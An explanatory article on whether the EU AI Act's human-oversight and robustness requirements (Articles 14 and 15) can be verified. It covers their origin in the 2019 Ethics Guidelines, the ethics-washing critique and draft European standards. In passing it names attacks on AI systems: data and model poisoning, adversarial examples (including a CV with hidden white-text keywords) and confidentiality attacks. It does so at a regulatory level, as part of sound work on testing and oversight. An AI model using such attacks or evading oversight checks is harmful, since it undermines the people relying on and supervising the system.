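# Can the EU's requirements of human oversight and robustness for AI be verified?

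## What the requirements say and how they became law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it requires that people can supervise AI systems used for risky purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and that those systems keep working when something goes wrong or someone attacks them. Both requirements come from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a voluntary document from April 2019 by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the requirements apply as law, a company will have to show that its system meets them, and an assessor will have to judge the evidence. How well they can do this depends first on the wording, which is exact in some places and open to interpretation in others.

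### The Guidelines of 2019

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from 28 countries and a wide range of professions and interest groups. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator, explains that governments and private bodies had already produced plenty of abstract principles. The group's more important task was to bring them "to the ground", for instance by working out what steps a developer should take to ensure human autonomy. The group published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and issued the final text on 8 April 2019.

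That text opens with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group derived seven requirements from these principles, and then turned the requirements into a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. The first two requirements are human agency and oversight, and technical robustness and safety. The other five cover privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness (including diversity and non-discrimination), the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

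In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), human agency and oversight means that AI systems should help people make informed decisions, foster their fundamental rights, and have proper oversight mechanisms. The Guidelines list three arrangements for oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in each decision. A human "on the loop" monitors the system as it runs and can intervene. A human "in command" decides whether, when and how to use the system.

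Technical robustness and safety covers resistance to attack, a fall-back plan for when something fails, and results that are accurate, reliable and reproducible. Accountability means someone is responsible for the system and its outcomes. It includes redress for people the system has harmed, and auditability, which means assessors can examine the algorithms, data and design process.

The guidelines were voluntary, and Smuha writes that the group wanted to keep them from becoming an "empty PR-exercise". Critics made a similar charge of "ethics washing" against the whole approach. After a pilot in the second half of 2019, the group turned its questions into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which came out in July 2020. Organisations that build or use an AI system use the checklist to assess themselves.

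### From guidelines to regulation

The Commission described the seven requirements as "guiding the upcoming legislative steps in AI". It proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final version appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The Act's recitals name the Guidelines. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They explain the law but impose no duties of their own, and the binding rules are in the articles. Under the European Commission's *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* lists all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles".

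Most of the relevant articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates a loan applicant's credit, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

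The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the wording of the articles on oversight and robustness. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, those duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The seven requirements fared unequally on the way into law:

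| Requirement of 2019 | Nearest counterpart for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 for providers, Article 26(2) for deployers |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15 |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on data sets; privacy stays with data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 13 on information for deployers, Article 12 on logs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Parts of Article 10 on bias, Article 16(l) on accessibility |
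| Societal and environmental well-being | None among the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 |
| Accountability | No single article; pieces in Articles 11, 12 and 17 to 19 |

Accountability became law mostly as a set of documentation duties. Providers must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and keep it for ten years. They must build systems that record events automatically, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Their quality management must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. A separate section on remedies covers redress.

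The law also dropped the part of the Guidelines' requirement on human agency and oversight that dealt with people's ability to make their own informed decisions. Article 14 is about the person who supervises the AI system. It covers a job applicant whom the software has ranked last, for example, only as someone whose fundamental rights the supervisor is meant to protect.

### Article 14: human oversight

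The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* sets the general standard that providers must design high-risk systems, including the interface, so that natural persons can "effectively" oversee them during use. The Act's list of definitions includes neither effective oversight nor human oversight.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore expected to deal with the problems that remain after good data, testing and robust design. This is difficult because the remaining errors may well be the ones that are hard to see.

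Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must use "either one or both" of two types of measures: those it builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those it identifies for the deployer to carry out. On its face, a provider could therefore rely entirely on measures carried out by the deployer, if they are proportionate to the risk.

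The detail comes in Article 14(4). The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it so as to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
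- (d) to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene, or to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (d) and (e) are powers that an overseer either has or lacks, while points (a) to (c) mostly concern the overseer's state of mind. The verb "enabled" applies to all five, so the provider must give the overseer the means to catch a bad output, but the paragraph doesn't require anyone to catch it. Point (b) is also limited, because a recruiter can understand automation bias well and still accept a system's ranking without questioning it.

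Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only numerical requirement in the article. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include many of the most obvious uses.

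### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15(1) requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle, but it does not set that level in figures. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage "the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) authorities. It sets no deadline for the benchmarks and does not require providers to use them.

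Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, along with known circumstances that could lower it. A buyer should therefore see some statement of how the system performed, though not necessarily one that allows comparison with a rival product.

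Article 15(4), which covers accidents, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Suggested means include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, its outputs can bias its later inputs, and providers must eliminate or reduce that risk as far as possible. For example, a CV-sorting tool might retrain on the careers of people it recommended, without data on how the people it rejected would have done.

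Deliberate attack comes under Article 15(5). Systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's defences must include measures against these:

- data poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the developer builds on;
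- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs altered on purpose so that the model gets them wrong;
- confidentiality attacks, for instance attempts to extract private training data through queries;
- model flaws, which the Act leaves unexplained.

A job applicant who hides flattering keywords in her CV, using white text on a white page, has made a crude adversarial example. But she is entitled to submit a CV, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether she is an "unauthorised third party".

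In the Act, "robustness" mainly concerns accidents, and attacks fall under cybersecurity. Machine learning researchers use the word for both. The wider sense is more useful here because robustness is hardest to measure when an attacker chooses the inputs.

Article 15 also sets three different standards. Performance must be "appropriate", and resilience to faults must be as great "as possible". Resilience to attack is required without a qualifier, but the next sentence requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and risks. Read literally, "as possible" requires the maximum, while "appropriate" requires only a sufficient level, which can easily be lower. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in these provisions and states that earlier work on the Act had paid them little attention.

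Two earlier articles narrow the gap somewhat. Under Article 8, compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9(8) requires providers to test before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to that purpose. The Act therefore requires a pass mark fixed in advance, but lets the provider choose it. Testing under Article 9(6) must ensure compliance with all the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. On a plain reading, then, a provider that describes its oversight measures but never tests them has not done enough.

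### Who owes what

The Guidelines addressed "AI practitioners", a term that covered developers, deployers and professional users. The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain puts its own brand on the tool or substantially modifies it, the chain becomes the provider.

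*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the full Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the amended Act divides duties between the software firm and the supermarket chain. The software firm must ensure that its tool meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, and must demonstrate this to an authority that makes a reasoned request. Under Article 26, the supermarket chain must use the tool according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor how the tool operates, and suspend use and report if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. Article 26(3) otherwise leaves the chain free to organise its own staff and resources.

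This division makes oversight awkward to check. The provider has to show before the sale that people can oversee the tool effectively, when it may not know who those people will be. Article 9(5) requires it to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of deployers. The deployer later decides who does the job, how many CVs they must review in an hour, and whether managers discourage overrides. Any of these could matter more than the interface. Yet the deployer's monitoring duty covers the system, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires anyone to measure how often the people overseeing it catch its errors.

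### What it takes to verify a requirement

A criterion is verifiable if two competent assessors would reach the same verdict on the same system, and if a bad system could fail. Agreement is necessary because the outcome would otherwise depend on who does the assessing, which is especially important because the Act lets many providers assess themselves. If bad systems could not fail, passing the assessment would give no information about whether a system is good.

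The criterion "a stop button exists" is easy to verify, because two assessors who look at the screen will agree, and a system without the button fails. But the criterion is narrower than the law, since Article 14(4)(e) requires that the system be able to halt "in a safe state". Defining a safe state is trivial for a CV-sorting tool, but it takes engineering analysis for a surgical robot in the middle of a cut. The button's existence also doesn't show that anyone would press it in time.

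It is easy to write a check that assessors will agree on. *Article 15*, a compliance list from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no check on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". Assessors are unlikely to disagree about the answer, but a system that did very badly in its robustness tests would still pass if the reports had been filed. As a criterion for robustness, the check therefore fails the second half of the definition.

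A bad system could fail the requirement for "an appropriate level of robustness", but two assessors might agree exactly on how much accuracy a system loses when its inputs are noisy and still disagree about whether the loss is acceptable. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to settle such disagreements.

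"The overseer remains aware of automation bias" is at the far end of the range. One assessor might accept a certificate from a training course, another might interview the overseer, and a third might observe how she behaves when the system is wrong. If the certificate is enough, the assessors can agree, but almost any deployer can pass by buying the course. If the overseer's behaviour has to be tested, somebody must plant errors among the system's outputs, record how many she lets through, and decide how many are too many. Article 14 doesn't prescribe such a test or set a limit on missed errors.

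## The view that the requirements are ethics in place of law

Some critics thought these words were deliberately loose. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group that wrote the Guidelines, called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a newspaper article the week they came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* includes extracts from the article. If he is right, there is little point in looking for tests in the requirements, because some of the people who shaped them wanted wording that would commit nobody to anything.

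### The charge of ethics washing

In slides published by the European Parliament, Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Wagner had already used the term in 2018, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger applied it widely, and in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he also accused technology companies of paying for university research to stall regulation.

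Whether guidelines count as ethics washing depends on the motive behind them. Good guidelines can be ethics washing if a sponsor hoped they would prevent a law, and poor ones are not if the people who wrote them wanted a law to follow. Motive can't be determined from the text alone, so the dispute has mostly been about who sat in the group and what they deleted.

Metzinger counted 23 of the 52 experts as coming from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, a report based on interviews with members, added the lobby associations to industry's total, bringing it to 26, exactly half. Loi's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the draft Guidelines from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and several Swiss researchers, gave 24 for business, 17 for academia, 5 for civil society and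 6 for others. The digital rights organisation Access Now complained of "a majority of business representatives", but business was the largest group in each of these counts without having a majority in any.

Metzinger's main evidence is what happened to the "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had the job of listing them. After several workshops they proposed ruling out autonomous weapons research, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members then pressed the group to drop the term "red lines". The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and lists "critical concerns" instead. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, blamed the deletion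 on the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

The deletion makes verification harder, because a ban is easier to check than a judgement about how to balance principles. Assessors could still argue over what counts as scoring citizens, but once they had a definition, they could check whether a system did it. Under the final text, developers weigh competing principles and document the result. Smuha points out that the text also says a system should not go ahead when no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But the organisation that wants to build the system usually decides whether one exists.

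This account comes from people who lost the argument, and some facts fit it less well. Smuha, the group's coordinator, reports that its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could have published a dissenting opinion, but none did, including Metzinger. She adds that on the most disputed points, members often did not divide by interest group. For example, Klöver and Fanta report that an ethicist, Virginia Dignum, and a philosopher, Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave unless the group dropped its concerns about long-term risks such as machine consciousness. Metzinger called the result "the best in the world on the subject". Industry influence probably explains the missing red lines, but not everything he disliked about the text.

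Metzinger also rejects the phrase "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense". He argues that only people can be trustworthy, and that good, robust AI will make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. He is right about robustness, since software for tracking dissidents could do well on a robustness test.

Loi raised a more practical difficulty. Developers update and retrain their systems, and it is unclear when an updated system stops being the one that people had reason to trust. An assessor faces the same problem, since a test result applies only to the version tested. The group answered the conceptual objection by adding a paragraph that extends trustworthiness to the people and processes around a system. That is reasonable, but it means an assessor has to examine a whole organisation as well as the software.

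### The lawyers' complaint

Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* also comes from inside the group, since one of its two authors, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member. The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but Access Now objected that they then leave out the lawful part. It wanted the Commission to map the laws that already apply to AI, find the gaps and fill them, so that "trustworthy AI" would not become "an empty brand name". The group had insisted that its assessment questions were not boxes to tick. Access Now replied that ethical reflection should come after the boxes for legal and human rights compliance, and that the urgent task was to work out which boxes those are.

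In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Molavi Vasse'i (2019) called the Guidelines a "procrastination of effective law enforcement". Parts of them restate existing law, such as data protection and discrimination law, but the document as a whole is non-binding, so a company might conclude that its legal duties had weakened. Molavi Vasse'i thought human rights law would have been a better starting point, because it is already binding and has a settled method for resolving conflicts between rights.

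The article also compares the Guidelines with the Beijing AI Principles, which contain much the same list although they come from what Molavi Vasse'i calls a "dystopian surveillance state". If the lists are so similar, the difference must lie in how people interpret the words. This is a serious problem for verification, since a requirement that two such different governments can endorse may not exclude much. Enforcement was also rare. Among 83 sets of AI guidelines, 21 were voluntary commitments, quality seals or something similar, and only three of those 21 mentioned any oversight or quality control.

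### Why principles may fail even when people mean them

This would matter little if companies acted on good principles anyway, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives reasons to doubt that they would. The four ethical principles behind the Guidelines closely resemble those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that the medical principles have influenced doctors because of features of medicine that AI development lacks.

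Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient duties of loyalty. A software company owes its main duties to shareholders, and nobody owes a comparable duty of loyalty to an applicant whom a CV tool rejects. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to better rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazis' experiments on human beings. The ethics codes of the two large computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison. A doctor can also lose her licence, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working.

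Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn a general principle into a rule for a particular ward. AI lacks such proven methods, and this is the difference most relevant to verification. Computing has methods for bringing values into design, but Mittelstadt calls them largely procedural because they bring ethical questions and affected people into the process but don't easily capture how far the finished system reflects a given value.

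One problem is that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are "essentially contested concepts". Reasonable people interpret them in conflicting ways because their political and philosophical beliefs differ, and agreement on the word hides the conflict until somebody has to write a specification. Mittelstadt describes moving from principles to norms to concrete requirements, with each step needing its own justification. Everyone may agree that the CV tool needs human oversight, but that agreement doesn't justify any particular requirement. Fewer people will agree that a recruiter must read every rejected CV, and fewer still that she must catch nine out of ten planted errors.

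Robustness is less contested than fairness, but the argument also applies when engineers have to decide how much lost accuracy is tolerable, and for whom.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI ethics principles meaningless, because companies can define them to suit products they have already planned; isolated, because the industry and the degrees that feed it largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because a breach has no consequences. He cites interviews at five companies that develop AI, in which everyone acknowledged that ethics was important but said that their development work did not take it into account.

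Munn, Mittelstadt and Molavi Vasse'i all cite the same experiment, in which Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with ethical decisions in short fictional cases. Some participants saw the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, but it made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the cases.

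That is decent evidence that reading a code changes little, at least in paper exercises, but it doesn't bear on principles that a regulator adopts and enforces. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis in which codes affected conduct where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them, so "useless" is too strong. Even Munn recommends work on accuracy and auditing as an alternative, which is roughly where someone trying to verify the requirements would start.

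### The self-assessment list

The 2020 checklist, known as ALTAI, was the expert group's own attempt to put principles into practice. Smuha recounts that the group had hoped to test a first version on a few real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time and proposed the 2019 pilot instead.

The final version is the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020). Its questions on oversight cover whether the overseers have had specific training, whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether the organisation has a way to detect and respond to harmful effects. Another question covers procedures against over-reliance on the system. The questions on attack cover whether the organisation assessed the forms of attack the system could be vulnerable to, and whether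 it considered data poisoning and model evasion. One of them is "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", meaning whether the organisation had people try to break it.

Nearly all of these questions are controls, which check that a safeguard or procedure exists, rather than tests, which measure how the system or its overseers behave. The question about red-teaming has the same weakness as Fraunhofer FOKUS's check on filed test reports. Where the list covers performance, the organisation sets the standard. One question is whether it aligned its testing requirements to "the appropriate levels of stability and reliability". The word "appropriate" later caused problems in Article 15.

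The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommended that a mixed team from inside or outside the organisation complete its assessment list. The team might include developers, data scientists, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. Organisations may pick the parts they consider relevant and add others, so two companies with similar products need not answer the same questions. The Guidelines are not binding, so a bad answer has no legal consequence. The group also expressly declined to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements, so good answers don't prove that it does.

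The pilot included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, and the feedback pointed to problems with the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules. According to the web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI responded by shortening the list, separating legal obligations from recommendations and limiting adjectives that are open to interpretation. The feedback was about how usable the questions were, not whether systems became safer or overseers more alert. But the group presented the list as an aid to "thoughtful reflection", and a list of questions can serve that purpose well without a pass or fail result.

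### The replies

Smuha answers the charge of ethics washing by pointing to the group's mandate. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and expert groups cannot make law, so she considers complaints about the voluntary status misdirected. The group also published policy recommendations in June 2019, again at the Commission's request. It called on the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Smuha considers both ethics and law necessary.

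Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of legislation because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. This supports the view, since the work on ethics did delay the work on law. But the delay lasted only months, and a nine-month deadline for a group of 52 people is enough to explain it.

Stix (2021), who also coordinated the group, concedes in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the balance between industry and civil society could have been better, and that few sets of AI principles have led to traceable policy changes. She recommends that drafters first study the technology, the existing law and public understanding, consult outsiders before, during and after drafting, and supply tools for putting the principles into effect. She treats the Guidelines as a promising case because the Commission's first plans for AI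 legislation, in 2020, based the duties for high-risk systems on the seven requirements.

Stix measures success by whether governments use the principles. A legislator can copy a principle into a statute, making it actionable in her sense, without making it any easier to check. Stix recognizes some of this danger, warning against "suitcase terms" that invite different interpretations. She reports an argument that even "safety" is such a term, since people and societies disagree about how safe is safe enough.

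Later events mostly favour Smuha and Stix. The first plans disappointed two ethicists from the group, who complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. But binding law followed, with fines for breaches, and Article 5 of the AI Act restored a few red lines, such as a ban on certain kinds of social scoring. This was therefore not ethics washing, if the term means permanently substituting ethics for regulation.

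The charge that the Guidelines delayed legislation is harder to dismiss, because the duties for high-risk systems will start to apply more than eight and a half years after the Guidelines came out. But nobody can know whether a law would have come sooner without them, and much of the wait is due to the legislative process and the 2026 postponement.

### What binding status leaves open

The Act answers the complaint that nobody could enforce the requirements, but it does not by itself answer Mittelstadt's complaint about methods. A broadly worded binding duty may constrain a company about as little as a voluntary one, because a duty to make oversight effective rules out little until somebody says how to recognise ineffective oversight. Developers chose the interpretation of the Guidelines that suited them, and providers can at first do much the same under the Act, since they set their own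 thresholds and many assess themselves. An authority can disagree afterwards, which is a real difference, but it will need grounds for disagreeing.

Molavi Vasse'i had noticed a related weakness in a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. It requires companies such as Amazon and Google to disclose the main parameters behind their rankings, but it sets no fines of its own and provides only for mediation and possible court action. The AI Act's fines fix that problem, but they don't help an authority decide whether a recruiter who glances at 200 rankings an hour is exercising oversight.

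In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) update the sceptics' argument. They use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that presents an AI system as favourably as possible by mentioning a human "in the loop" without showing what the human achieves. The phrase is literal in control engineering, where sensors send information to an operator and the operator sends instructions back to the machine. Wilson and colleagues argue that a typical decision system has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A company that uses the phrase can therefore suggest that a person controls the system when that person only sees its outputs.

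The EU's data protection rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may escape them by adding a person to the process. Wilson and colleagues find that the meaning of effective oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act is "not yet clear in legal terms".

The paper by Wilson and colleagues is short and conceptual, and it doesn't count how many companies behave this way. Article 14 also avoids the phrase they mainly criticize. The Guidelines referred to humans in and on the loop, and the Act improves on this by listing particular things an overseer must be able to do. But the Act still faces the question they want people to ask about any claim of human oversight, which is what effect the human has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

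This accusation is more useful than that of ethics washing because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A provider could rebut it with figures on how often the people overseeing its CV tool changed a ranking and how often those changes were right.

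## The view that standards make the requirements checkable

The AI Act doesn't require anyone to produce figures on overrides, but supporters of technical standards don't see this as a defect. For decades, EU product law has stated the result it wants in broad terms, and engineers have set out in separate standards how to reach it and how to check it. If the supporters are right, the tests that sceptics have been looking for in the Act belong in the standards.

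### How product law fills in open words

The AI Act relies on the EU's system of product safety law, in which provisions such as Articles 14 and 15 count as "essential requirements". *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines an essential requirement in the usual way, as one that sets out the results to attain, or the hazards to deal with, "without specifying the technical solutions for doing so". The law omits these solutions deliberately, because prescribing a technique would tie providers to the methods in use when the law passed.

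This approach works best for products like toys. EU law requires the parts of a toy for a child under three to be too large to swallow or inhale. The European toy standard tests this with a small cylinder about as wide as a young child's throat, and if a part fits inside, the toy fails. Two assessors using the same cylinder will agree, and good paperwork can't get a dangerous toy through the test.

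In 2025, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC to draft standards for the AI Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews such standards once they are drafted and, if the review is positive, publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a provider who follows a standard meets the requirements it covers.

The vocabulary of the 2025 draft leaves open whether the AI drafts contain anything like the toy cylinder. CEN-CENELEC defines verification as confirmation, through "objective evidence", that a product or organisation fulfils specified requirements. The evidence can come from a test or from a review of documents. The draft has a separate term, validation, for verification in which the specified requirements are also adequate for the intended purpose. A provider could therefore verify that every recruiter has attended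 a course on automation bias without validating that the course is adequate to stop them from trusting the machine too much.

"Effectiveness" is also defined, for management systems, as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A provider that planned very little oversight and delivered it would do well by this measure. Assessors do not have to apply this definition to the word "effectively" in Article 14, but it shows how easily "effective" can come to mean "as planned".

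The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, welcomed its approval. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says the standard translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". This description is fair, but a company can have a sound process and still sell a tool whose overseers miss most of its errors.

### The draft standard on human oversight

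The draft that deals with Article 14 is prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation). DIN, the German standards institute, published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN sells the draft from 105.20 euros, but the table of contents is free. The clause titles indicate what kind of check each clause could support, though not how strict the clause is.

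The clauses on intervention come closest to a test like the toy cylinder. They deal separately with disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state, and an assessor can try each one. With a CV tool, she could let the software reject an applicant, have a recruiter overrule it, and see whether the applicant reappears on the shortlist. Reversal is a harder test, because the rejection email may already have gone out. The provider has to define the safe state separately for each product, as the surgical robot showed, but an assessor can then check whether the machine reaches it.

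A system could also clearly fail the clause on "reaction timeframe". That clause follows one on identifying risk scenarios, so the provider would presumably work out how long an overseer has in each scenario between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Suppose a machine can injure someone within three seconds of that sign, and operators in a trial need five seconds to notice and react. Oversight then fails for that scenario, even if the manual is good. A recruiter overseeing a CV tool that sends out rejections after two days would have two days to react.

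Some systems act faster than any person can, and the draft has a clause on the "technical infeasibility" of real-time human intervention. Assessors can check a provider's claim of infeasibility by comparing the system's speed with a person's, but the consequences of the claim matter more. A system can fail the clause if the provider must then add another safeguard or reduce the risk. If the provider only has to record its reasons, the clause in effect exempts the systems that people can least control.

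DIN also lists a clause on "overload and conflict". A provider could in principle measure overload, for example by establishing that reviewers stop noticing errors when they handle more than 40 CVs an hour. But the deployer sets the workload, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The provider could still state the limit in its instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow, and an authority could then compare the limit with the deployer's records.

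The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Alerts are the easiest to test, because an assessor can feed the system known bad cases and count how many it flags. Retrospective review is useful only while someone can still undo the harm. For example, a recruiter who reads a sample of last month's rejections may find a mistake after the job has gone to somebody else.

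The draft seems to narrow the provider's freedom to leave all oversight to the deployer, with one clause on the conditions for doing so and another on "limitations on residual risk". How much it does so will depend on how much residual risk is acceptable, a question that falls under another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the risk management draft covers methods for deciding whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. Such a method does not itself set the level, so providers could apply the same method and reach different answers.

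Two clauses cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause goes beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness. If it requires providers to plant errors and limits how many the overseers may miss, it would come closer than anything else in the drafts to measuring effective oversight. If it requires only that the provider run some test and file the results, a tool whose overseers missed every error could still pass. Both clauses fit on a single page along with the start of the next topic, which suggests that their requirements are modest. Before the sale, the provider also has no access to the supermarket chain's recruiters, so it would probably test its own staff or paid volunteers, who may behave differently.

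The other oversight clauses mostly concern training material, instructions, technical documentation and tools that help the overseer interpret an output. An assessor can confirm that these exist and read them, but a provider that had produced them would rarely fail the assessment on these clauses.

BSI describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector". Because it has to cover both CV tools and surgical robots, it can hardly set a specific number of seconds or rate of missed errors. At best it can require each provider to set and justify its own numbers.

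### Counting to two

Remote biometric identification is the exception, because the Act itself sets a number. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match, so no theory of effective oversight is needed to see that confirmation by one person is not enough.

The draft standard devotes five clauses, about three pages, to this rule, and an assessor could turn several of them into tests. One clause covers the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". To test it, the assessor can confirm a match once and try to pass it on, which the system should refuse. She can then log in again under the same name, confirm the match a second time, and see whether the system counts her as two people. Another clause covers the independence of the reviewers, and she can check whether the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict before giving her own. An authority could also check a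 deployer's records to see whether two different people confirmed each match before anyone acted on it.

The rest of the rule is less exact. Checking "competence" and "training" again means checking certificates, and the draft has a clause on the reviewers' competency. Counting the reviewers also doesn't measure their accuracy. Two reviewers who confirm every match they see would meet the required number without preventing any wrongful arrests.

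### The drafts on cybersecurity and robustness

CEN-CENELEC sent out prEN 18282, the draft that covers deliberate attacks, for comment in May 2026 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The drafters promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution "adequately achieves" a given goal. This is the closest thing to a direct answer to the sceptics in the open parts of the drafts.

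The draft follows the list in Article 15(5) and, for each item, sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack and to limit the damage. A separate clause covers generative AI. Before choosing measures, the provider has to describe the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks.

A separate chapter covers testing. For adversarial examples, the provider has to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and address "attacker knowledge assumptions". These assumptions are part of a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and can change. Any verdict depends on them, because a system may withstand an outsider who can only send it queries but fail against someone with a copy of the model. Two assessors who assume different attackers will disagree about the same system, so requiring providers to declare the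 assumption removes one source of disagreement.

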